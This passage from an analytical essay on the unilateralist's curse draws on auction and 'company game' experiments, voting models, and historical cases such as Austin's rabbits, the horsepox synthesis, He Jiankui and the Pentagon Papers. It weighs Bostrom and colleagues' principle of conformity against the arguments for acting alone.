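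In experiments that John Kagel and Dan Levin published in 1986, people who had already taken part in one or two such auctions avoided the winner's curse when there were three bidders. When there were seven, people with the same experience lost so much to it that most went bankrupt. According to Cox and Hayne, bidders don't reduce their bids enough as the number of rivals increases. In their auction, a bidder who had learned to subtract 900 from every estimate would still lose an average of 450 per win against six rivals who did the same.

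The bidders may have learned from their losses to bid less without understanding why, which would explain why they didn't apply the lesson to a larger auction. However, extra rivals also make an auction harder to win, which tempts people to bid more. A unilateralist who cares only about the common good doesn't have that temptation, and so may respond to the size of a group better than the bidders did.

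Another experiment has no rival buyers. In *Same Process, Different Outcomes*, Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015) asked students to make an offer for a company. The seller knows the company's value and accepts any offer at least that high. The company is worth one and a half times that value to the buyer, who knows only which values are possible. The easy version has five equally likely values: 38, 60, 90, 130 and 240.

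The five possible values average about 112, so the company is worth about 167 to an average buyer. A buyer who offers 130 loses about 11 on the average purchase, even though the offer looks like a bargain, because the seller will refuse it if the company's value is 240. When the seller accepts, the value averages only 79.5, which makes the company worth about 119 to the buyer. The best offer is 60.

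In the difficult version, the value can be any whole number from 21 to 120. The company is worth an average of about 106 to the buyer, but any offer above 63 loses money on average. Most individuals could solve the easy version, but only a minority could solve the difficult one.

The seller was a computer program, and the instructions explained how it made its choices, so buyers didn't have to guess how anyone else would reason. They only had to realise that a low-value company is more likely to be for sale at their price, and many still failed to. The seller's acceptance is bad news about the company, just as other people's choice not to act is bad news about the action. In both cases, the news matters only if the person's own choice takes effect, so they have to imagine receiving it before they choose.

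The unilateralist's problem is harder because it also involves other people's reasoning. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* analyses a group of researchers, any of whom could write a paper that may do harm. Suppose there are five of them, the paper is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each researcher has evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the other four would each have written the paper on favourable evidence, the fact that none did means all four had unfavourable evidence. A researcher with favourable evidence should then put the chance that the paper is beneficial at only 7%.

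But if everyone follows this reasoning, they all stay silent whatever their evidence, and no one can learn anything from their silence. A researcher therefore has to judge how far the others have followed the same reasoning, which was unnecessary with the computerised seller.

People sometimes consider that their choice matters only in certain circumstances. The participants in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* who voted to convict against their own evidence may have worked out what the other votes would imply. But if they were trusting the other jurors to catch a mistake, the same habit would be dangerous when one person's approval is enough for the group to act.

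### Practice and teamwork

Casari and colleagues reviewed nine earlier experiments with the company game and found that a reasonable amount of practice and feedback did not eliminate the mistake in any of them. Researchers had tried paying people for good results, giving them hints, putting their intellectual reputations at stake and recruiting unusually analytical participants.

The feedback in the game may be too noisy to learn from. In the easy version, an offer of 130 leads to a profit in half of the purchases, and the largest profit is 65, so a buyer can easily mistake a bad policy for bad luck. The evidence from auctions is somewhat more encouraging. Cox and Hayne say that most first-time bidders fall victim to the winner's curse whatever the number of rivals, so the experienced bidders in Kagel and Levin's small auctions had improved. Some of that improvement could be due to selection,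 though, if people who lost badly were less willing to come back.

Dangerous decisions often involve a team, which might do better than its members would alone. To test this, Casari and colleagues had all participants play six rounds of the company game individually. Some then continued alone for another 20 rounds, while others formed groups of three. Each member first proposed an offer, then the three discussed the proposals in an online chat and agreed on a single offer.

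The groups did better than individuals in the easy version and worse in the difficult one. When members disagreed, the group tended to settle on the middle proposal, even if another was better. As an invented example, suppose each person has a 60% chance of finding the right answer. The chance that at least one of three people finds it is 94%, but the chance that at least two do is only 65%. If each person's chance is 20%, those chances fall to 49% and 10%. Condorcet's jury theorem applies here again, this time to errors in reasoning.

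If only a minority of a company's managers have thought about the other companies that could act, the point may well get lost in an ordinary discussion. The minority has a better chance if it can show that it is right. Casari and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups performed nearly as well as their best member when a correct solution was easy to recognise, but only as well as their average member when it was hard to demonstrate. They also note that the best offer in the company game is easier to explain than the best bid in an auction, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. The case for raising one's threshold does depend on what others do, so it is probably closer to the auction in how hard it is to explain.

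Two auction experiments with teams had mixed results. Cox and Hayne compared individuals with groups of five. According to Casari and colleagues, people in groups earned more than individuals when all the members had the same information, but about the same when the members had to share different pieces of information.

That second result is disappointing because separate estimates should be a large advantage. In Cox and Hayne's auction, five estimates typically cover a range of about 2,400. By their formula, a group that sees all five and bids against six similar groups needs to bid only about 450 below the midpoint of the range, compared with a reduction of 1,350 for a bidder with one estimate. Groups therefore can't rely on more information to help them unless they combine it well.

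In the other experiment, by Matthias Sutter and colleagues, teams of three overbid more often than individuals and earned less. The researchers attributed this to teams being more aggressive when they compete with other teams. If that is right, teamwork could make things worse among rival laboratories, even if it helps a panel with no competitors. Neither experiment is a direct test, because the bidders wanted to make money for themselves.

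### Would laboratories and governments do the same?

For ethical reasons, no experiment can give its participants control over something really dangerous. In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, the policymakers and other professionals had relevant experience, but they responded to scenarios and faced no consequences. Laypeople with no special expertise played the economic games, where their choices did have consequences, though tiny ones if the prizes were like those in Baldava's version.

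Professional experience may matter more for some tasks than for others. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of research on courts, argues that only fairly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges, are likely to generalise to judges' actual decisions. In most of the evidence it covers, laypeople behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks. By this standard, the scenario studies deserve more weight than the games. But judges have years of practice in applying the law, while few people in any profession have practice in allowing for others who could take the same action, so experts may have less of an advantage here than in their usual work.

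Larger stakes could make people either more or less cautious. People ought to be more afraid of being responsible if they might cause a disaster, and a government that acts alone may also have to fear retaliation. But scientists receive credit for publishing first, and companies earn money from successful products. Lewis and colleagues deliberately excluded such rewards by giving everyone the same goal, so their experiments provide little evidence about how often people would act when they also stand to gain.

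People in organisations can also escape sole responsibility without becoming more careful. A director who is nervous about approving an experiment can ask a committee to sign off on it. If the committee relies on the director's own risk estimate, its approval adds almost no information, but everyone involved can feel that the decision wasn't theirs alone. As a result, the fear that would have restrained a director acting alone may no longer restrain anyone.

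Real decisions are also harder because they offer less feedback. Cox and Hayne's bidders learned the item's true value after every auction, over at least 30 rounds, whereas a government considering the first large release of sulphate would have no earlier results to learn from. In auctions, people who overbid also go bankrupt, which leaves more cautious bidders. No similar process removes the less cautious decision-makers when the damage from a mistake falls on everyone.

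Unlike the players in the two-box game, laboratories and governments can consult one another before they act. *Group size and common value public goods* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant had private information about how much the group would gain if its members contributed to a common project. Participants could send a message to the others before deciding whether to contribute. Everyone had a reason to exaggerate the gain so that the others would contribute, and people exaggerated more often in larger groups. Even so, communication led to better decisions in groups of every size. People considering a dangerous action may be able to learn from one another in the same way, provided that they know who else could take it and that secrecy doesn't prevent them from asking.

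## Norms against acting alone, and the case for defying them

People may still disagree after consulting one another, and many never get the chance to consult. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity for both situations. It applies to anyone acting for the common good in a group where each member can carry out or block an action regardless of what the others do. They argue that such a person should become less likely to act or block alone, just enough that if everyone did the same, the group could expect to take neither too many actions nor too few.

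The name "principle of conformity" is a little misleading, because the principle doesn't require anyone to follow the majority. A person whose estimate is favourable enough may still go ahead alone. The principle also covers vetoes, so someone who can block an action should do so less readily than their own doubts suggest. The right amount of extra caution is whatever would work if everybody complied, which leaves open what to do when some people won't.

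### Talking, adjusting or deferring

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply. The members of the group can share what they know until they agree. Each can adjust their estimate to account for the others' judgement. Or each can keep their own opinion but let the group decide what happens.

Sharing information can help a great deal when one person lacks an important fact. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine, funded David Evans and Ryan Noyce, the University of Alberta virologists who synthesised horsepox. According to KPBS (2018), the company's head, Seth Lederman, thought that no natural sample of horsepox was available for vaccine research. He said he would not have been interested in synthesising the virus if he had known he could get one. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a sample, which Evans had traced in 2014. However,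 Lederman said this after the project had attracted criticism, and Noyce and Evans (2018) write in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that another reason for synthesising the virus was that it left them free to use it commercially. Telling Lederman about the sample might therefore not have stopped the project.

People often can't share information easily. They may not know who else is able to act, and some discoveries, like a way to make HIV airborne, are too dangerous to share. Discussion can fail even when everyone is well informed, as it did for the forecasters who argued about AI for two months.

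Adjusting one's estimate, which in practice means using a higher threshold, avoids these difficulties, but few people can do the calculations. Bostrom and colleagues therefore put most of their effort into the remaining approach, deference, which they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought." A scientist can still believe that a discovery should be published, and say so, while accepting the group's decision to keep it secret.

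How binding the norm of deference is depends on a person's moral theory. Rule consequentialists, who judge a rule by what would happen if people generally accepted it, could regard deference as a real duty. Others could treat it as practical advice for people who want to do good and know that they make mistakes.

### Whose decision to defer to

Letting one arbitrary person decide would remove the bias, but few governments or laboratories would agree to that. They are more likely to obey institutions they already accept. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help people make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and seek outside advice. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped, although the agreement had no legal force.

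Journals that screen papers separately can still recreate the original problem, because an author can try one after another and needs only one acceptance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reports that two leading journals rejected the horsepox paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* reports that several people had written to journals urging them not to publish it. The two rejections may have had nothing to do with safety, since leading journals turn down most papers. If each journal would independently make the mistake of accepting a dangerous paper 16% of the time, an author who tries three will succeed about 40% of the time.

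National laws have the same weakness, because the most permissive country can decide for everyone. By their own account, Noyce and Evans deferred to existing institutions. They had their own institution's approval, told the World Health Organization about their plans, paid for a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, objects that an independent group of experts from several fields should have weighed the expected benefits before the work began. Noyce and Evans could follow Canada's rules without anyone asking whether the rest of the world wanted the experiment.

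Where no suitable institution exists, people can organise a majority vote and accept the result. Five independent judges voting this way make few mistakes, but somebody has to recruit the voters, and people have to agree on who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three people able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions who would bear the consequences are against. A vote among the three would approve the action. The electorate could instead include everyone affected, everyone competent to judge, or at least those who could have acquired the ability to act but chose not to. Each of these groups is harder to identify than the people able to act, and a large one may be impossible to consult in secret.

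There is also a case for excluding those who won't accept the result of a vote. Suppose four of five countries promise to accept the result of a vote on cooling the planet, but the fifth wants to vote and intends to go ahead even if it loses. Letting it vote seems unfair to the four that have given up some of their freedom. In the model with five independent judges, though, excluding it doesn't change the outcome. If the fifth country favours the programme, it goes ahead anyway. If it doesn't, the programme needs three of the other four votes whether or not the fifth can vote. A harmful programme with a value of −1 goes ahead 17% of the time whether or not the fifth country is excluded, compared with 3% if all five accept the result. Exclusion is useful only if the prospect of it persuades the fifth country to accept the result too.

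People who can't communicate can imagine a vote instead, and act only if they think a majority would approve. Bostrom and colleagues admit that this works less well when people overestimate how many others share their views. Even without this bias, in the model with a prior centred on zero, an actor with a favourable estimate should expect most of the others to have favourable estimates too, since all the estimates depend on the same true value. An actor with no other evidence will therefore imagine winning the vote whenever they want to act, so the exercise won't change their decision. It helps only if they have other evidence of what people think, such as published objections or the fact that many others could have acted and didn't.

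### Rabbits and bombs

A historical case demonstrates the unilateralist's curse only if other people could have taken the same action, they declined because they judged it harmful, and the person who went ahead underestimated the harm. A bad outcome alone is not enough, because recklessness or shared optimism could have caused it.

Bostrom and colleagues regard Thomas Austin as the clearest example. Austin, a wealthy settler in the Australian colony of Victoria, imported rabbits from England in 1859 to hunt. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*, rabbits colonised two thirds of the continent within 50 years and now cost the Australian economy more than $200 million a year. Austin clearly underestimated the harm, and many others could have done what he did.

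But the others had not held back. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) cites records of more than 90 importations to the mainland before Austin's, at least 30% of which were described as releases into the wild. Another landowner, Thomas Holt, also imported rabbits for sport, according to the Australian National University's *Life sentences Australia's rabbits*.

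Educated people were enthusiastic too. Biodiversity Heritage Library's *If it Lives, We Want It* (2018) describes the Acclimatisation Society of Victoria, which the colony's most eminent scientists ran to import useful and attractive species. In 1862 the society's annual report listed the rabbit among its successes because it already swarmed "in hundreds in some localities". Austin would probably have won a vote among landowners or scientists, so his rabbits are a better example of shared optimism than of the unilateralist's curse.

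The optimism was fairly reasonable, given what people knew. Alves and colleagues compared the genes of 62 rabbits from across mainland Australia and found that 57 belonged to a single group, which they trace to Austin's shipment. An earlier genetic study had argued for several origins. Most earlier imports were domestic rabbits, which either died out or stayed near where they were released. Austin's shipment included wild rabbits, which were probably better suited to living in the open. The harmlessness of earlier rabbits over seventy years was therefore poor evidence about what his would do, but few people at the time could have known that.

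The number of importers would have mattered even if each had known the risk exactly. If every shipment had a 1% chance of starting an invasion, 90 shipments would have about a 60% chance of starting at least one. Correcting for the most optimistic importer would not have removed this danger. Somebody would have had to add up the risk from all the shipments and limit their number.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb worked. Bostrom and colleagues believe that only four governments knew the mechanism until then, and each had kept it secret. The magazine's staff accepted that the article might help other countries build a bomb, but thought it was more important to break the secrecy that kept nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

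Four had declined to publish and one chose to, but the four were governments that already had the bomb and did not want others to get it, so their silence is weak evidence that publication would harm the world as a whole. It is also unclear how much was still secret. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* counts more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had already disclosed at least one of the three concepts the government wanted to protect. Even if every piece was public, assembling them could still have helped a bomb-maker.

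In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) granted the government's request to temporarily bar the magazine from publishing the restricted material, and he later granted a longer injunction. According to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, he reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation, leaving nobody to enjoy the right to publish. This reasoning applies the break-even formula to an enormous loss, so even a very small chance of disaster is too high. But his order restrained only one publisher, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed an article containing restricted information. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication did more harm than good, so the case doesn't pass the third test either.

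### A virus, two babies and some balloons

Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but anyone who can build it from purchased DNA has learned much of what they would need to build smallpox. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether synthesizing the virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse.

Others could have done the work, though probably not many. Noyce and Evans stress that it took advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities that few people have. They also argue that their paper revealed little, since talented scientists could have worked out the method from earlier publications.

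It is harder to show that other laboratories held back because of the danger, since they may simply have seen little to gain. Koblentz points out that Tonix's vaccine would be valuable only if four things were true: modern smallpox vaccines descended directly from horsepox, horsepox would be safer than those vaccines, existing vaccines were not safe enough, and somebody would buy a new one. If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 24%. Koblentz doubts every one of them. The United States had already signed a contract in September 2017 for up to 132 million doses of a vaccine that avoided the heart problems of older ones. If a laboratory passed up the project for lack of customers, Evans could have learned about the project's benefits from that decision, but not about its risks.

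Specialists disagree on how dangerous it was to publish the horsepox synthesis. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, conclude that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, and too difficult for some people who might misuse them. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that the paper made it easier to create smallpox and that its benefits did not justify this. Noyce and Evans call the risk "clear, if unquantifiable". A few years without a smallpox attack would not settle the disagreement, because even if publication added a 1% chance of an attack, the most likely result would still be no attack.

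Critics of the horsepox work also faced a dangerous choice, because anyone who raised the alarm told more people that they could make smallpox in a similar way. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) notes that the published methods led to media coverage that spelled out what they could be used for. Public attention didn't last. When Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, hardly anyone seemed to notice, according to *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020). Vaccinia is the basis of existing vaccines, so the virus itself was less alarming, but the announcement showed that the company had not been deterred.

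There is much better evidence that others declined on principle in the case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Many other laboratories had the same tools, but three years earlier the organisers of an international summit had called it irresponsible to attempt such editing before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. His editing was less precise than he had intended, and parents have safer ways to avoid passing on HIV.

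A Chinese court jailed He Jiankui for three years in 2019 after finding that he had pursued fame and profit and used forged ethics documents, so he was not simply a well-meaning scientist with an unusually favourable estimate. The norm of obeying existing institutions already applied to him, and he evaded it. Better statistical reasoning might have changed his estimate, but the forgery suggests that he knew others would object and went ahead anyway.

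Private companies have also released cooling aerosols. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", launched balloons in Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban on such experiments. Academic researchers had been far more cautious, and a group at Harvard spent years trying to arrange a small outdoor experiment before abandoning it in 2024. A few grams have no effect on the climate, since cooling it by one degree would take millions of tonnes a year. Any harm from the launches would have come from making the public and governments more hostile to research, which is difficult to measure. The company also stood to make money. Almost anyone can launch a balloon, so one actor can easily ignore other people's restraint, but the launches are not evidence that a country would do the same on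 a scale that would affect the climate.

### Restraint agreed in advance

Groups have sometimes agreed to hold back. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss whether it was safe. Any laboratory could have carried on, but Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Scientists there agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

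The moratorium probably held partly because it was short and would end in a decision. This also limited what was lost by pausing. Noyce and Evans observe that genetic engineering, once seen as a threat to humanity, has since greatly improved people's lives. A permanent ban would have sacrificed those benefits, whereas a pause of less than a year only delayed them. The pause was a reasonable precaution even if the danger later turned out to be small, because nobody knew that in 1974.

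Mirror bacteria are hypothetical cells built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such cells and that the bacteria could spread uncontrollably. Some of these scientists had themselves worked towards creating mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe.

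The warning about mirror bacteria came before anyone could make one, which gives it an advantage over a vote among people who already have a technology. No one had yet built a career or a company on mirror bacteria, and the optimists had not formed a separate group. But the restraint has to last much longer than the recombinant DNA moratorium did. As the methods become cheaper, more laboratories will have to go along with it, including ones whose staff had no part in the original discussion.

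A shared pause is harder to arrange when the people able to act are competitors. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies coordinate the pace of progress. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed that the companies needed to pace progress. According to the news site ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

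Companies can rush ahead even if they agree completely about the risk. Suppose two companies both know that releasing a new system would do more harm than good. To use illustrative figures, a company gains 1 if it alone releases the system and loses 2 if only its rival does. Each loses 1 if both release, and nothing changes if neither does. A company is better off by 1 if it releases, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release the system and lose 1 each, when they would have lost nothing if both had held back.

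Nobody in this example has made an estimation error, so raising thresholds to allow for such errors wouldn't help. The companies need an agreement that each can check the others are keeping. A developer who sincerely considers the system safe would still be dissatisfied, because it would see the pause as a pure loss. One can distinguish the two situations by asking a company whether it would stop if it were certain that its rivals would too. A company driven by competition should say yes, while one with a lower estimate of the risk should say no. The answer is only partly informative until a real agreement is on offer, because before then a company can promise to join without having to stop.

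### Ellsberg and the value of defiance

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, to the press in 1971. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. If Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this might seem a bad result.

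One of their replies is to include outsiders in the imaginary vote, since many members of the public might have wanted to know what the papers contained. This allows the principle to permit what Ellsberg did, but it also makes the principle easy to manipulate. Almost anyone who wants to act can think of a group that would approve, so a person has to choose the voters before knowing how they would vote. Members of the public also couldn't have judged documents they had not read.

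A rule of obeying existing institutions doesn't give a clear answer either. The government's secrecy rules forbade the leak, but the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the papers because the government had not shown that publication would do grave enough harm.

A more convincing reply is that Ellsberg's colleagues were poor judges of the common good. A commenter on the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that most of the people who chose not to leak the papers had taken part in the activities the papers revealed. Their refusal could reflect self-protection or loyalty, so it gave Ellsberg less reason to lower his own estimate. However, dissenters who wrongly distrust their colleagues can use the same reasoning.

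The essay argues more broadly that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the habit of conforming already discourage people from acting alone, so a new principle against it would slow progress further. It adds that with obviously dangerous technologies, such as weapons, people understand the harm, and well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem. The essay lists people whose defiance did good, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov.

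Some of these examples support the case for acting alone better than others. Tubman led people out of slavery and Schindler protected Jews from the Nazis. Their opponents did not share their goals, so neither had reason to defer to them. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. His example supports requiring several approvals before a launch, because he held up a dangerous action that others might have taken. Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, is a better example because his colleagues also wanted their patients to live. But he could try handwashing in one hospital, count the deaths and stop if it failed. The case for acting alone is strongest for reversible experiments like his, and it does not automatically extend to irreversible ones.

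Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall. If people in the past deferred too much to authority, the curse could have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Successful rebels may also be more memorable than failed ones. Whatever the historical balance, they suspect that scientists today need less encouragement to act independently, because universities and prize committees reward originality. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

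Freitas-Groff suggests in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* that if people already conform to about the right degree by instinct, deliberately conforming more would make them too cautious. Suppose five people in the earlier model already use the best threshold, 1.13, by instinct. If each learns about the curse and adds another 1.13, the harmful action goes ahead 0.3% of the time instead of 8%, but the beneficial one goes ahead only 42% of the time instead of 95%. Such excess caution is probably not typical, since the policymakers, doctors and other professionals in the experiments were usually not cautious enough by instinct. It could still occur in a profession that punishes mistakes severely.

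### Where institutions already do the job

Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks society already manages the problem in most areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should usually send it on for testing, because later stages are meant to find them. One optimistic judgement is enough to start the process but not to put the drug on sale. Entrepreneurs also pursue many ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of these ideas fail, but society gains from the few that succeed, and investors bear much of the loss.

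Armstrong seems less alarmed than the thought experiment suggests he should be, even about cooling the planet. He finds it hard to believe that a single city would begin a project of global importance against the wishes of the rest of the world. Countries have long dealt with pollution through slow negotiations, in which they share information and the powerful ones eventually accept a compromise. Such negotiations would weaken the curse even if none of the negotiators had heard of it.

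Armstrong makes exceptions for three kinds of danger. Institutions are poorly prepared for rare disasters because they adapt to problems that have already occurred. They also fail where regulation is weak, as in the 1920s, when companies began adding lead to petrol and governments had little ability to control pollution. And they are often absent when a technology is new. Governments can more easily regulate a small company's product after problems appear than withdraw one that a large technology company has supplied to many people at once. Writing in 2016, Armstrong thought future AI would belong in all three categories, though the AI of the time did not.

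His exceptions cover much of what worries people about the curse, so his practical disagreement with Bostrom and colleagues is small. Biology offers some support for these exceptions. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that existing security measures are badly suited to dangerous information, as opposed to dangerous materials. Governments can't recall a published method the way they can lock up the remaining samples of smallpox. Noyce and Evans's approvals show that a project can pass through several institutions and still fall into one of Armstrong's gaps.

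### Deference that hides information

A group that discourages people from acting alone may also discourage them from thinking for themselves. Another commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a country where 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. Anything the guru supports appears to have a large majority behind it, even though that majority reflects only one person's opinion. The remaining 10% belong to many different groups and all think the guru is wrong, but they look like eccentrics.

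The same thing can happen on a small committee. When five independent judges vote on the harmful action with a value of −1, a majority wrongly approves it 3% of the time. If two of them copy a third, those three always form a majority. The error rate then rises to 16%, the same as for one judge deciding alone, even though the minutes would still record five votes.

The commenter's solution, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", is close to the slogan of Bostrom and colleagues. It answers the objection in principle, because people can form and defend their own estimates while leaving the decision to the group. In practice, they also have to speak up. If a scientist privately disagrees but goes along with the others in silence, colleagues who later count the refusals will take that silence as evidence of agreement.
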